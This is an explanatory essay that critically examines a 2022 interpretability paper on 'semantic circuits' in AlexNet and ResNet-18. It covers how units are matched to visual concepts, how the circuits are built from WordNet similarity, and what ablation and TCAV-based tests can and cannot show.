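# Semantic circuits in convolutional networks and their importance for related tasks

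## The claim and the background it needs

A semantic circuit is a group of units inside an image-recognition network that respond to related visual concepts, such as shirts, sweaters and trousers. Massidda and Bacciu (2022), in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed a method for finding such groups and tested how a network performs without them. Their main example uses AlexNet, an early and fairly small convolutional network, trained here to name the kind of place a photograph shows. They found 27 units whose activity matched six clothing-related concepts and switched them all off. The network became about eight percentage points worse at recognising clothing stores, while its performance on most other kinds of place fell much less.

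Two computer scientists at the University of Pisa presented this work at ECML PKDD, a European conference on machine learning and data mining. In the abstract, they call the neurons in these circuits "pivotal for the network to perform effectively on semantically related tasks". A "task" here means recognizing one class of scene. In the introduction, they use "pivotal" again but write of visual categories instead of tasks.

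"Pivotal" is a strong word with no technical definition. If it is accurate, an engineer could use a dictionary's grouping of concepts to find the units in a network that a given ability depends on. The result would not support that use if almost any damage to the network would have hurt the same classes.

### How a convolutional network names a scene

A photograph enters a convolutional network as a grid of numbers. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, the filter, across the grid and computes one number at each position. The number is large where the patch under the filter resembles the pattern its weights encode. Together these numbers form an activation map, a coarse picture of where in the photograph the pattern occurs. A layer has many filters, and each produces its own map, called a channel.

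Massidda and Bacciu treat each channel as one unit, which they also call a neuron. They write a layer's output as an N × H × W block of numbers, where N is the number of units and each unit has a map H cells high and W cells wide. AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer has 256 units. The fully connected layers after it fit the same notation with H = W = 1, because each unit there produces a single number for the whole image.

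Each layer works on the maps of the layer before it, so later units can respond to more complex things. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues found mostly colours and textures in AlexNet's first two convolutional layers and higher-level concepts, such as objects, further up. The network learns these responses in training, which starts from random weights and adjusts them over many labelled photographs until the right class tends to receive the highest score. The labels for a scene network name only the place, such as "closet", and not the objects in it, such as "shirt". In *Places* (2017), Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues observed that units responding to particular objects emerge anyway, presumably because objects help to tell places apart.

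The last layer has one unit for each class. The softmax function turns the outputs of these units into positive scores that add up to one, and the class with the highest score is the network's top prediction. Zhou and colleagues print the five highest scores that VGG, a deeper network than AlexNet, gave to a photograph of a drugstore: supermarket 0.286, hardware store 0.248, drugstore 0.120, department store 0.087 and pharmacy 0.052. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class has the highest score, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it is among the five highest. The drugstore photograph therefore counts as correct only for top-5 accuracy. Zhou and colleagues consider this measure more suitable for scenes, since several labels may fit one picture equally well. On their validation images, AlexNet reaches 53.17% top-1 accuracy and 82.89% top-5 accuracy.

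Massidda and Bacciu measure damage by the class accuracy drop, which is the top-5 accuracy on the images of one class before the removal minus the accuracy after it. Accuracy drops only when the correct class falls out of the top five, so the score of that class can fall considerably with only a small drop in accuracy. For example, if removing the clothing units moves "clothing store" from first place to fourth, behind three other kinds of shop, the top-5 accuracy does not change. A drop may also appear more readily in classes that have many close rivals for the five places, as a shop does among other shops.

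### The photographs, the labels and the taxonomy

The network in the example learned from Places-365, a subset of a database of more than ten million photographs that Zhou and colleagues gathered through search engines and checked with the help of crowd workers. Places-365 covers 365 scene classes and has 1,803,460 training images in total, plus 50 validation images and 900 test images per class. Validation accuracy for a single class is a coarse measure because each image accounts for two percentage points, so a drop of eight points means that the network classified four fewer photographs correctly.

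Some of the classes are very similar. The crowd workers kept confusing certain pairs, such as "operating room" and "hospital room", and Zhou and colleagues ran another round of labelling for 53 ambiguous pairs they identified in the full database. Such classes may be fragile: a network recognises them by a narrow margin, so almost any damage can make it misclassify them. In a list of the worst-hit classes, this fragility can be mistaken for an effect of what the missing units encoded.

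Places-365 does not record which objects appear in a photograph or where. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers need images labelled pixel by pixel, so Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, from five existing collections. A concept's mask is the set of pixels in an image that are labelled with that concept. One pixel can belong to several masks. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues list 584 object classes in Broden, besides scenes, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Massidda and Bacciu use only the object labels and count 672 of them. Researchers then match units to concepts using an alignment score, which measures how well the places where a unit is active match a concept's masks. As Bau and colleagues point out, a unit that responds to something recognisable but absent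 from Broden will score badly.

Broden's labels form a flat list, in which nothing connects "shirt" with "sweater". Massidda and Bacciu took the connections from WordNet, a lexical database of English that groups synonyms into sets, one for each meaning, and links the sets by relations. The main relation between nouns is "is-a". For example, a cat is a feline, a feline is a carnivore, and a carnivore is an animal. Massidda and Bacciu assigned each object label in Broden to an entry in WordNet. This let them create masks for concepts that nobody had labelled, since every pixel that shows a cat or a dog also shows an animal, and raised the number of usable concepts from 672 to 1,177. They also used the taxonomy to measure how close two concepts are. A semantic circuit is a set of units, in one layer or several consecutive layers, whose concepts are close together in the taxonomy.

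Two concepts can belong to the same scene without being close in WordNet. A shirt and a sweater are close because both are garments, but a clothing store is a kind of shop, so the is-a hierarchy places it far from the clothes it sells. When Massidda and Bacciu describe the worst-hit classes as related to the circuit, they are therefore using a different relation from the one that connects the concepts within the circuit. This relation depends on what such places typically contain, and the body of their paper defines no measure for it. That hardly matters for "clothing store" and "closet", because nobody would dispute that they are related to the circuit, but a reader could argue either way about "gift shop", another class that lost accuracy.

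### Ablation

Ablation means switching off units in a trained network, usually by setting their output to zero, and measuring the change in performance. The reasoning comes from the study of brain lesions. As *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains, if damage to a brain region leads to a deficit in some behaviour, researchers assume that the region helps produce that behaviour. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues argued that because the method had proved useful for studying systems as large and opaque as vertebrate brains, it was worth trying on artificial networks, whose internal organisation also comes from learning rather than design.

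"Ablation" has a second, more common use in machine learning. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* that most "ablation studies" remove or replace a component of a design, usually before training, to show that the component was worth adding. A lesion study instead damages the trained network, so its result bears on what the network has learned. Pruning also deletes weights or units, but engineers prune to make a network smaller and faster, so they look for the parts that matter least.

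The effects of damage are much easier to study in an artificial network than in a brain. An experimenter can remove any set of units, however scattered, test the network on the same images as before, then restore the units and repeat the test with another set. Hütten and colleagues did this with 100 random selections for each amount of damage.

Inferring a unit's function from the damage caused by removing it still has weak points. Later layers may hardly ever have received a zero from that unit during training, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of methods for analysing networks, warns that zeroing can introduce disruptions that never occur in normal operation. Some of the loss may then come from the unusual input rather than the missing information, so some researchers substitute the unit's average value instead. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes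 another difficulty, that single neurons and small clusters often encode several concepts at once. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. If some of the 27 clothing units are polysemantic, removing them takes away more than information about clothing, and accuracy on very different classes may also fall.

### Three parts of "pivotal"

The effects of ablation can vary widely between units, even in a small network. Meyes and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with 20 units in its first hidden layer and an accuracy of 94.6%, and removed those units one at a time. Removing unit 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, and by around 30 on 6 and 8. Removing unit 19 lowered overall accuracy by only 11.6 points, and most of that drop was on the digit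 1. Removing unit 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Calling a unit "pivotal" could therefore mean that it matters a great deal to many classes, like unit 12, or mainly to one, like unit 19.

Applied to semantic circuits, the word contains three separate assertions:

1. *Harm*: removing the circuit lowers the network's accuracy.
2. *Selectivity*: the accuracy on related classes falls further than the accuracy on unrelated ones.
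3. *Excess over control*: this gap between related and unrelated classes is wider than the gap that appears when the experimenter removes a comparable set of units.

The simplest comparable set is a size-matched control, which has the same number of units as the circuit, chosen at random from the same layers. The invented figures below show why each assertion needs its own evidence. They give the average drop in class accuracy, in percentage points, for clothing-related classes and for all others, first with the circuit removed and then with the control removed.

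| Invented case | Without the circuit: clothing classes | Without the circuit: other classes | Without a random set: clothing classes | Without a random set: other classes | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Harm |
| B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | Harm, selectivity |
| C | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Harm, selectivity, excess over control |

In case A the circuit matters equally to every class, as it might if its units carried information about edges or brightness that all classes require. Its clothing labels would then be a poor guide to its function. Case B is easier to misread. An experimenter who removed only the circuit would see the most damage to clothing stores and closets, and would naturally attribute it to the loss of the clothing units. But removing the random set damages the same classes most, so the pattern comes from the classes, which may simply be fragile. The damage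 depends on which units are missing only in case C, and an experimenter can't tell B from C without running the random-set control.

The control has to be the same size as the circuit because the effects of removing units do not simply add up. When Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of units from their digit network, the effect was stronger than the sum of the effects of removing the same units singly. Removing 27 units may therefore do far more harm than removing a handful, whatever concepts they encode. The control also needs repeated random draws to show how much damage is typical, because single units differ widely. In the digit network, removing unit 12 lowered performance by 44.5 points, while removing unit 6 lowered it by 1.4.

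## How units are matched to visual concepts

Massidda and Bacciu label units with a modified version of Network Dissection. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe the method as treating each unit as a segmentation model, which marks the pixels where an object appears. The unit was not trained to do this, but if its strongest activity falls almost only on houses, "house" is a reasonable label.

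### From activation map to score

An activation map contains continuous values, so the researchers must first decide which of them count as active. They run every Broden image through the network, collect the unit's values at all positions, and set a threshold that only 0.5% of these values exceed. Positions above the threshold count as active. This makes one position in 200 active on average, but a unit could be active over half of one photograph and nowhere in the next 99.

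The map is also much coarser than the photograph. Zhou and colleagues enlarge it before applying the threshold, using bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring cells with intermediate values. Massidda and Bacciu apply the threshold first, then resize either the on-off mask or the concept mask to match the other's shape. This assumes that each cell depends only on the patch of the photograph directly beneath it, although it actually depends on a larger region, the receptive field. They acknowledge that their resizing ignores how the layers' step size and border padding affect that region.

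Once the two masks have the same shape, scoring them means counting pixels. In the invented grid below, a shirt covers four of 25 pixels and a unit is active on six. S marks pixels with only the shirt, U marks pixels where only the unit is active, and B marks pixels with both.

```
.  .  .  .  .
.  S  B  U  .
.  B  B  U  .
.  .  .  U  .
.  .  .  .  .
```

Let C be the number of concept pixels (4), A the number of active pixels (6) and I the number of pixels in both masks (3). The last column of the table shows the case where the unit is active on the whole grid.

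| Score | Formula | Unit active on 6 pixels | Unit active on all 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union (IoU) | I / (A + C − I) | 3/7 = 0.43 | 4/25 = 0.16 |
| F1 | 2I / (A + C) | 6/10 = 0.60 | 8/29 = 0.28 |
| σL | I / C | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

With a real dataset, the researchers sum I, A and C over all the images before dividing. IoU and F1 always rank concepts in the same order because F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Massidda and Bacciu treat the two as equivalent, but their own score, σL, can rank concepts very differently because it leaves out A, the total area where the unit is active.

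Zhou and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts pass, they keep the one with the highest score. This threshold is low, so they asked crowd workers whether the resulting labels described the image patches that most activated each unit. The test covered units that people had already found interpretable, in an AlexNet trained on scenes. In the fifth convolutional layer, 71% of the votes on the automatic labels were positive, compared with 91% for descriptions written by people. In the fourth layer, the figures were 59% and 82%. The labels are informative, but a fair number are wrong or miss what the unit mainly responds to. For one unit, the method chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

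### Masks for concepts that nobody labelled

Massidda and Bacciu changed the score and also added general concepts from WordNet, such as "animal". They form the mask of a general concept by taking the union of the labelled masks below it in the taxonomy, a step known as mask propagation.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example in which a more general concept is the better label. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit is active only on the dogs and the cat. The IoU, computed over pictures instead of pixels, is 0.67 for "dog", 0.33 for "cat", 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal". "Pet" has the highest IoU and is the correct description. Without propagation, it would be a candidate only if someone had labelled it. The effect is also large in a real network, AlexNet, where propagated concepts made up more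 than half of all the concepts that Massidda and Bacciu matched by IoU, even at low thresholds.

Propagation helps general concepts much less under σL. In the same example, σL is 1 for "dog", "cat" and "pet", so it gives no reason to prefer the general concept. When the merged masks do not overlap, the parent's σL is the average of its children's scores, weighted by pixel count, so it can never exceed the highest of them. Ranking by σL therefore tends to put narrow concepts at the top.

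### Recall and units with several meanings

σL is what statisticians call recall: the share of a concept's pixels on which the unit is active. Massidda and Bacciu derive it from a probabilistic model and write it as L(Y = 1 | Z = 1), where Y stands for the presence of the concept and Z for the activity of the unit. This is easy to misread. L denotes a likelihood, so the expression gives the chance that the unit is active where the concept is present. The chance that the concept is present where the unit is active is a different quantity, precision, which equals I / A. On the grid above, recall is 0.75 and precision is 0.5.

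They prefer recall because of polysemantic units, which respond to unrelated concepts. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues looked for such units in ResNets (a family of deeper networks) trained to recognise objects. For each unit in the second-to-last layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most, cropped them to the relevant part, and checked whether the crops fell into two clearly separate groups. One unit responded to both hairy dogs and mazes, and another to both lipstick and boars.

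IoU penalises units that respond to several unrelated concepts. Suppose a unit is active on every pixel of four such concepts, all equally large, and nowhere else. Three quarters of its active area lies outside each concept, so each has an IoU of only 0.25 but a recall of 1. If the unit covers only a fifth of each concept and is also active elsewhere, all four IoUs can fall below the threshold. Massidda and Bacciu argue that IoU would miss such partial matches and that recall reveals them.

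Recall also does not penalize units for missing labels, an advantage they do not mention. Pixel labels are never complete. If a shirt unit is active on a shirt that nobody labelled, its IoU falls, but its recall does not change because recall is calculated only over pixels labelled as shirt.

Their main illustration is unit 196 in the last block of ResNet-18, a network trained on the scenes of Places-365. These are its five best concepts by each score:

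| Best by IoU | IoU | Best by σL | σL |
|---|---|---|---|
| house | 0.098 | bandstand | 0.631 |
| shelter | 0.035 | pavilion | 0.568 |
| building | 0.031 | shed | 0.469 |
| roof | 0.025 | greenhouse | 0.403 |
| hovel | 0.021 | circus tent | 0.401 |

Only "house" passes the IoU threshold of 0.04. Massidda and Bacciu note that both lists name things visible in the ten images that activate the unit most, and that those given by σL are more specialised. Everything on either list is a building, part of a building or something close to one, so the unit does not look polysemantic in the sense of the lipstick and boars example.

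The two lists together also bound precision, through the identity 1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1. "Bandstand" is not among the top five by IoU, so its IoU is at most 0.021. Since its recall is 0.631, its precision is at most about 0.02. The unit is therefore active on 63% of all bandstand pixels, but at most about 2% of the area on which it is active shows a bandstand. "House" is not among the top five by σL, so its recall is at most 0.401, which makes its precision at least 0.11. "House" is therefore a far better guess than "bandstand" for what the unit is responding to in a new photograph.

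### The limit set by the 0.5% rule

Since σL ignores the total active area, a unit that is active everywhere would score 1 for every concept. The 0.5% rule prevents this, but it also limits how high the score can go. Let N be the number of positions in the dataset and q the share of them that a concept covers. The concept then has qN positions and the unit is active on 0.005N. The overlap cannot be larger than the active area, so

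recall ≤ 0.005N / qN = 0.005 / q.

For the clothing circuit, Massidda and Bacciu required σL to exceed 0.3. A concept can only reach that if 0.005 / q is above 0.3, so it must cover less than about 1.7% of the positions. A concept that covers 10% of them, as walls or sky might, cannot score above 0.05 even if all of the unit's active positions fall on it. The six clothing concepts include the general concepts "garment" and "clothing", so these must also cover less than about 1.7% of the positions.

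This derivation assumes that both shares are counted over the same positions, which may not be exactly true. Zhou and colleagues, for example, set the activity level on all the images but compute the score only on images with a label of the relevant type, such as an object. If those images contained half of all positions, a unit could be active on up to 1% of them, and the ceiling would double to 0.01 / q. Massidda and Bacciu's formulas sum over the whole dataset, so both shares cover the same positions, but resizing the maps can still change the active share a little.

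IoU has the same upper limit for large concepts and another for small ones. If a concept covers a share q of the positions that is below 0.5%, its IoU cannot exceed q / 0.005, because some of the active area must fall outside the concept. Only concepts that cover between 0.02% and 12.5% of the positions can therefore reach a threshold of 0.04. σL has no such limit for small concepts, so even a very rare concept can score 1.

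A recall of 0.3 is still well above the average of 0.005 expected from a unit whose activity is unrelated to the concept. But scores for rare concepts are unreliable, and some labels in Broden have as few as ten samples. Comparing the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer with 1,177 concepts also produces about 300,000 pairs, some of which may pass by chance. Oikarinen and colleagues advise testing a label on images other than those used to choose it. Massidda and Bacciu do this for directions (weighted combinations of units), which they train on one part of Broden and score on another, but they do not split the data this way for single units.

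### Layers without positions

Network Dissection was designed for convolutional layers. Massidda and Bacciu also apply their scores to fully connected layers, where a unit's activation map is a single cell. Stretching that cell to the size of the image makes the unit active on either every pixel or none. A unit that responds to a photograph of a closet therefore counts as active on the shirts, the door and the carpet alike.

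Recall then measures the share of a concept's pixels that lie in photographs to which the unit responds. A unit that recognised closets by their shelves could get a high σL for "shirt" because closets contain shirts. If shirts cover 2% of each photograph in which they appear, and a unit responds to exactly those photographs, its recall for "shirt" is 1, but its IoU is only 0.02, which is below the usual threshold.

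This could matter for the clothing circuit. Massidda and Bacciu examined AlexNet's last two convolutional layers and its three fully connected layers, but they say only that the circuit's 27 units come from hidden layers. Some of these units may therefore have been labelled as clothing units because of the kind of scene they respond to. Removing such units would probably make the network worse at recognizing clothing stores and closets, but it would reveal less about how the network uses clothes in an image.

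### What else activates the unit

The main objection to recall is that it ignores everything else that activates a unit. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) measured these other activations in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*. They labelled 64 units from the last hidden layer of a ResNet trained to classify scenes, using about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. They then searched Google Images for each label and recorded how often a unit responded to pictures of its own concept and to pictures of other things.

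Unit 43 had the label "central reservation", the strip between the two directions of a road. It was active on 95.5% of the pictures that showed one and on 85.0% of those that did not. Counting the unit as active only above 40% of its highest recorded activation reduced the second figure to 19.7%, and a 60% threshold reduced it to 2.9%.

These figures do not apply directly to σL, because Dalal and colleagues counted whole images and their loosest criterion accepts any activation above zero, whereas the 0.5% rule keeps only the strongest responses. They report false alarms for the stricter criteria but not recall, so it is unclear how much recall falls as false alarms decrease. The study does show that recall near 1 can occur with very little selectivity, and the precision of at most 2% for "bandstand" suggests that the 0.5% rule does not remove this problem.

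A single "skyscraper" unit responded to 99.4% of skyscraper pictures and 54.9% of other pictures. Four such units were active together on 80.6% of skyscraper pictures and 13.1% of the others. A group of units with related labels may therefore be more specific than any of its members, at least when all of them are active at once.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores by deleting a random half of a concept's labels and checking whether each score dropped, as it should when a description becomes too narrow. σL, which they call "precision" because they treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity, never dropped for ideal units that match their concept perfectly. For real units in vision and language models, it dropped in 45.7% of cases, while IoU dropped in 93.6%. σL often fails to drop because deleting half the labels at random halves both I and C, which leaves I / C about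 the same. They conclude that researchers should not rely on such a score alone.

In another of their tests, σL did almost as well as IoU. They used units whose function they knew, such as those in a network's output layer, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. σL reached 0.80, IoU 0.81 and ordinary correlation 0.88, where 1 is perfect. But an output unit usually represents one class, so this test provides little evidence about the polysemantic units for which Massidda and Bacciu recommend σL.

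The 2022 paper already answers the objection by arguing that the two scores measure different things. IoU finds concepts that activate a unit exclusively, and σL finds concepts that produce "higher than usual activations". On this view, a polysemantic unit should have several labels, none of which has to account for all of its activity. This defence is fair as long as the reader sees all the labels. But a semantic circuit keeps only the labels that are related to one another, so a unit can be included in the clothing circuit because of its "sweater" label even if most of its activity has nothing to do with clothes. Membership in the circuit is therefore good evidence that a unit responds to clothing, but weak evidence that it responds mainly to clothing.

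### Labelling since 2022

Newer methods depend less on a fixed list of labelled objects. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) let the user type in any concepts, and a separate model, CAT-Seg, draws the masks. Their labels are logical formulas of up to three concepts, such as "(cat or dog) and white", chosen for the highest IoU. They cite mask propagation as a forerunner but note that it can only move from specific concepts to general ones, while their method can also move from general to specific.

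They report precision and recall alongside IoU, which answers much of the objection above. They call recall detection accuracy, a measure that Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) proposed in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, a year before σL. In a ResNet-18 trained on Places-365, they scored 512 units over the range of each unit's highest activations. The best formulas averaged 0.18 precision and 0.14 recall with masks drawn by people, and 0.21 and 0.14 with masks from CAT-Seg. So even three concepts together cover only about a fifth of the area where a typical unit is most active.

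The choice of vocabulary also affects the label. For these highest activations, the two kinds of mask led to the same concepts only 56% of the time, and the mismatches were often near-synonyms such as "CD player" and "video player". One unit seemed to respond to shops or shop windows, but the dataset had no labels for these, so the unit was labeled "trade name". When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the IoU rose. They also found that a network trained only on birds gave an IoU of 0.33 for "pool table" when they tested it on indoor and street scenes. A high score can therefore occur because the images are unfamiliar to the network. This risk is lower for a scene network tested on Broden, which contains many scenes.

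Two methods from 2026 do without masks. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) compares the images that activate a unit with similar images that do not, to separate the unit's own feature from things that tend to appear alongside it. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose labels and an image generator to produce pictures that test them. This is repeated over several rounds, and the record of those rounds helps to show whether a unit is polysemantic. Oikarinen and colleagues had warned that scores based on generated pictures favour labels that are too specific, just as σL does. Free-text labels would also have to be mapped to WordNet before anyone could build semantic circuits from them.

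## How matched units are joined into circuits

Matching leaves a list of pairs, each made of one unit and one concept it responds to. Massidda and Bacciu turn this list into circuits in three steps:

1. They keep every pair whose alignment score exceeds a threshold. For the clothing circuit, this was a recall of 0.3.
2. They draw an edge between two pairs if the concepts are similar enough and the unit in one pair comes from an earlier layer than the unit in the other.
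3. They collect the connected components, which are groups of pairs that one can reach from one another by following edges. Every component with more than one pair is a circuit.

Each node in the graph pairs a unit with one label, so a unit with two labels appears twice. If a unit matches both "shirt" and "lamp", its shirt pair can join a clothing circuit while its lamp pair joins a different one. This keeps polysemantic units from merging unrelated circuits. However, switching off such a unit in an experiment removes it from both circuits.

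Every edge runs from one layer to a later one, so a circuit needs units in at least two layers. Two shirt units in the same layer can be in the same circuit only if units in other layers connect them. A shirt unit with no edges is not part of any circuit, however well it matches "shirt".

Units are joined without regard to the strength of the learned connections between them. A unit in a fully connected layer receives input from every unit in the layer before it, so the order of the layers shows only that one unit could influence another. The edge between two units is the same even if the weight between them is close to zero or negative. The weights matter only indirectly, because they determine what each unit responds to and therefore which label it gets. Massidda and Bacciu took the word "circuit" from neuroscience, and other researchers reserve it for units linked by strong learned connections.

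### How similar two concepts are

To decide whether two concepts are similar enough, Massidda and Bacciu use a measure that Jiang and Conrath proposed in *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy*. It combines the WordNet hierarchy with word counts from a large body of text. The information content (IC) of a concept c is

IC(c) = −log P(c),

where P(c) is the probability that a noun in the text refers to c or to anything below c in the hierarchy. Rare, specific concepts have a high information content. The concept at the very top covers every noun, so its information content is zero. The distance between two concepts depends on their own information content and on that of their nearest common ancestor:

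distance = IC(c₁) + IC(c₂) − 2 × IC(ancestor).

Pinkal (2009), in *ComSem Similarity*, lists the values for "hill" and "coast". The probability of "hill" is 0.0000189, so its information content is 15.69 (using base-2 logarithms). The information content of "coast" is 15.50, and that of their nearest common ancestor, "geological formation", is 9.15. The distance between "hill" and "coast" is therefore 15.69 + 15.50 − 2 × 9.15 = 12.89.

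To compare this distance with a threshold, one must first convert it to a similarity, usually by taking the inverse, which gives 1 / 12.89, or about 0.08. Jiang and Conrath instead subtracted the distance from the largest possible one. In the body of their paper, Massidda and Bacciu specify neither the conversion nor the source of the word counts. They probably used the inverse, since their thresholds were 0.2 and 0.7, and even the least similar of Jiang and Conrath's 30 test pairs scored above 10 on the subtracted scale.

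Taking the inverse of the distance makes the scale uneven. MetaCPAN's *WordNet::Similarity::jcn*, the manual for one implementation, gives an example in which distances of 3, 4 and 5 become 0.333, 0.25 and 0.2. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.25 lowers the maximum permitted distance from 5 to 4, while raising it from 0.65 to 0.7 lowers it only from 1.54 to 1.43.

The similarity score also depends on which text the word counts come from. In *Sample usage for wordnet*, a guide to the Python language-processing toolkit NLTK, the similarity of "dog" and "cat" is 0.449 with counts from the Brown Corpus, a general collection of American English, and 0.285 with counts from the Book of Genesis. With a threshold of 0.3, a dog unit and a cat unit would be joined by an edge using the Brown counts but not the Genesis counts, even though the network is the same.

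There is good evidence that the measure matches human judgments of similarity. On their 30 noun pairs, Jiang and Conrath found a correlation of 0.811 with human ratings for the formula above, and 0.828 for a version with extra adjustments. Counting the steps between two words in the hierarchy gave only 0.600, while ratings from a repeat of the survey with new participants correlated with the original ratings at 0.885. In *Evaluating WordNet-based Measures of Lexical Semantic Relatedness*, Budanitsky and Hirst (2004) compared five WordNet measures on finding and correcting spelling errors, and Jiang and Conrath's did best. Both tests were about words, so neither shows that concepts close together in WordNet also share units in a network trained on photographs.

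People rated "furnace" and "stove" as very similar, but Jiang and Conrath's measure gave the pair about the same score as "glass" and "magician" (17.8 and 17.1 on a scale where identical concepts score 30). WordNet places furnaces and stoves in separate branches that meet only at "artifact", so a furnace unit and a stove unit would probably end up in different circuits, even if the network used them together. The measure also follows only is-a links, so it cannot connect a part to its whole, such as a door to a house.

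### How the threshold shapes the circuits

Two concepts can end up in the same circuit without being similar, because a chain of edges may connect them. Pinkal's figures include the concepts between "hill" and "coast", so it is possible to follow such a chain:

| Concepts | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| hill, natural elevation | 2.58 | 0.39 |
| natural elevation, geological formation | 3.96 | 0.25 |
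| geological formation, shore | 4.39 | 0.23 |
| shore, coast | 1.96 | 0.51 |
| hill, coast (directly) | 12.89 | 0.08 |

Suppose a network has one unit for each of these five concepts, and the units alternate between two layers so that the layer order permits every link. With a threshold of 0.2, all four links in the chain qualify, so "hill" and "coast" are in the same circuit even though their similarity to each other is far below the threshold.

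General concepts make such chains more likely. The distance between two concepts is the sum of their distances to their common ancestor, so each is closer to the ancestor than to the other. In the clothing circuit, a "garment" unit could join a "shirt" unit and a "trouser" unit that are too far apart to be joined directly. Most general concepts get masks only through mask propagation, so that step affects which circuits appear as well as which labels units receive.

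Raising the threshold can increase or reduce the number of circuits. In the example, a threshold of 0.2 gives one circuit of five units. At 0.3 the two middle links disappear, which leaves two circuits of two units each, and "geological formation" belongs to neither. At 0.45 only "shore" and "coast" still form a circuit, and at 0.6 there are no circuits. In a real network some circuits would remain at any threshold, because two units in different layers with the same label have a distance of zero.

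Massidda and Bacciu likewise report that low thresholds merge all the pairs into one graph and high ones leave few connections. They counted the circuits in ResNet-18 across a range of thresholds, matching units once by IoU and once by recall. They set the alignment thresholds, 0.04 and 0.2, so that both scores matched a similar number of concepts. Recall produced more circuits, which they describe as "meaningful". The higher count alone is weak evidence that the circuits are meaningful, since it could also result from one large circuit breaking into pieces.

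The threshold has no natural value, so the boundary of a circuit is partly the researcher's choice. Massidda and Bacciu chose 0.2 for the clothing circuit. A higher value might have split off some of the 27 units, and a lower one might have added units for other man-made things.

### A separate test of influence

Since the algorithm does not check whether the members of a circuit affect one another, Massidda and Bacciu tested this separately by calculating a weight for each edge. They did this only after finding the circuits, because the calculation takes a lot of computation. The weights therefore did not affect which units belong to a circuit.

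The method adapts TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To measure how much stripes matter to the class "zebra", they train a linear classifier to distinguish photographs of striped things from random photographs by their activations in one layer. The classifier yields a direction, a weighted combination of units that stands for "striped". For each zebra photograph, they then compute whether a tiny step in this direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which it would.

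Massidda and Bacciu replace the zebra score with the activation of a second direction in a later layer, and count positions instead of photographs. For an edge from "vertebrate" to "animal", they take all positions that show an animal and ask at how many of them a tiny step along the earlier "vertebrate" direction would raise the activation of the later "animal" direction. The weight of the edge is

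weight = (animal positions where the activation would rise) / (all animal positions) − 0.5.

It ranges from −0.5, if the activation would rise nowhere, to 0.5, if it would rise everywhere.

They report the weights for part of a circuit in ResNet-18, which has 16 learned directions for six animal-related concepts. There is one direction per concept in each layer, so the circuit must extend over at least three layers. These are the weights between two successive convolutional layers near the end of the network:

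| Earlier direction | Later direction: animal | Later direction: placental mammal |
|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.114 | 0.210 |
| vertebrate | 0.358 | 0.368 |
| placental mammal | 0.061 | 0.259 |

The weight of 0.358 means the influence is positive at 85.8% of the animal positions. The smallest weight, 0.061, corresponds to 56.1%. A weight measures how consistent the influence is, not how strong, because it depends only on the sign. A barely noticeable increase counts as much as a large one, as Kim and colleagues point out about the original score. A weight also describes the effect of a very small change, so removing a direction altogether could have a different effect.

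The edge weights were consistently positive in the circuits that Massidda and Bacciu tested. When they randomised the concepts of a circuit as a control, the average weight was zero, which rules out the measure being positive for any two directions in successive layers. They conclude that representations of similar concepts positively influence each other through the network.

The animal concepts are also nested, since every placental mammal is a vertebrate and every vertebrate is an animal. The high similarity threshold of 0.7 favours nested concepts. For a concept and one of its ancestors, the distance depends only on the share of the ancestor's mentions in the text that belong to the narrower concept. If the logarithms are natural and the similarity is the inverse of the distance, that share must be at least 24% to pass a threshold of 0.7. "Dog" and "cat", which are similar but not nested,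 would fall below the threshold with either set of word counts in NLTK's guide.

If most of the animals labelled in Broden are mammals, the masks for the three concepts are nearly the same, so the classifiers learn from nearly the same examples. The three directions in a layer could then be versions of a single "animal" direction, and the positive weights would show little more than that the network passes information about animals from one layer to the next. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call two concepts entangled when the direction for one also responds to the other, and warn that a TCAV score for the first then includes the effect of the second without the researcher noticing.

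The randomised control cannot show whether the positive weights come from the taxonomy or from shared pixels, because random concepts are rarely nested. A stricter control would use concepts that are far apart in WordNet but overlap or appear together in photographs about as often as the circuit's own. If their weights were just as positive, shared pixels would be enough to explain the result. For related concepts, Kim and colleagues suggest training the classifier to separate one from the other, for example vertebrates from other animals, instead of separating each from random images. Massidda and Bacciu trained a classifier for each concept independently.

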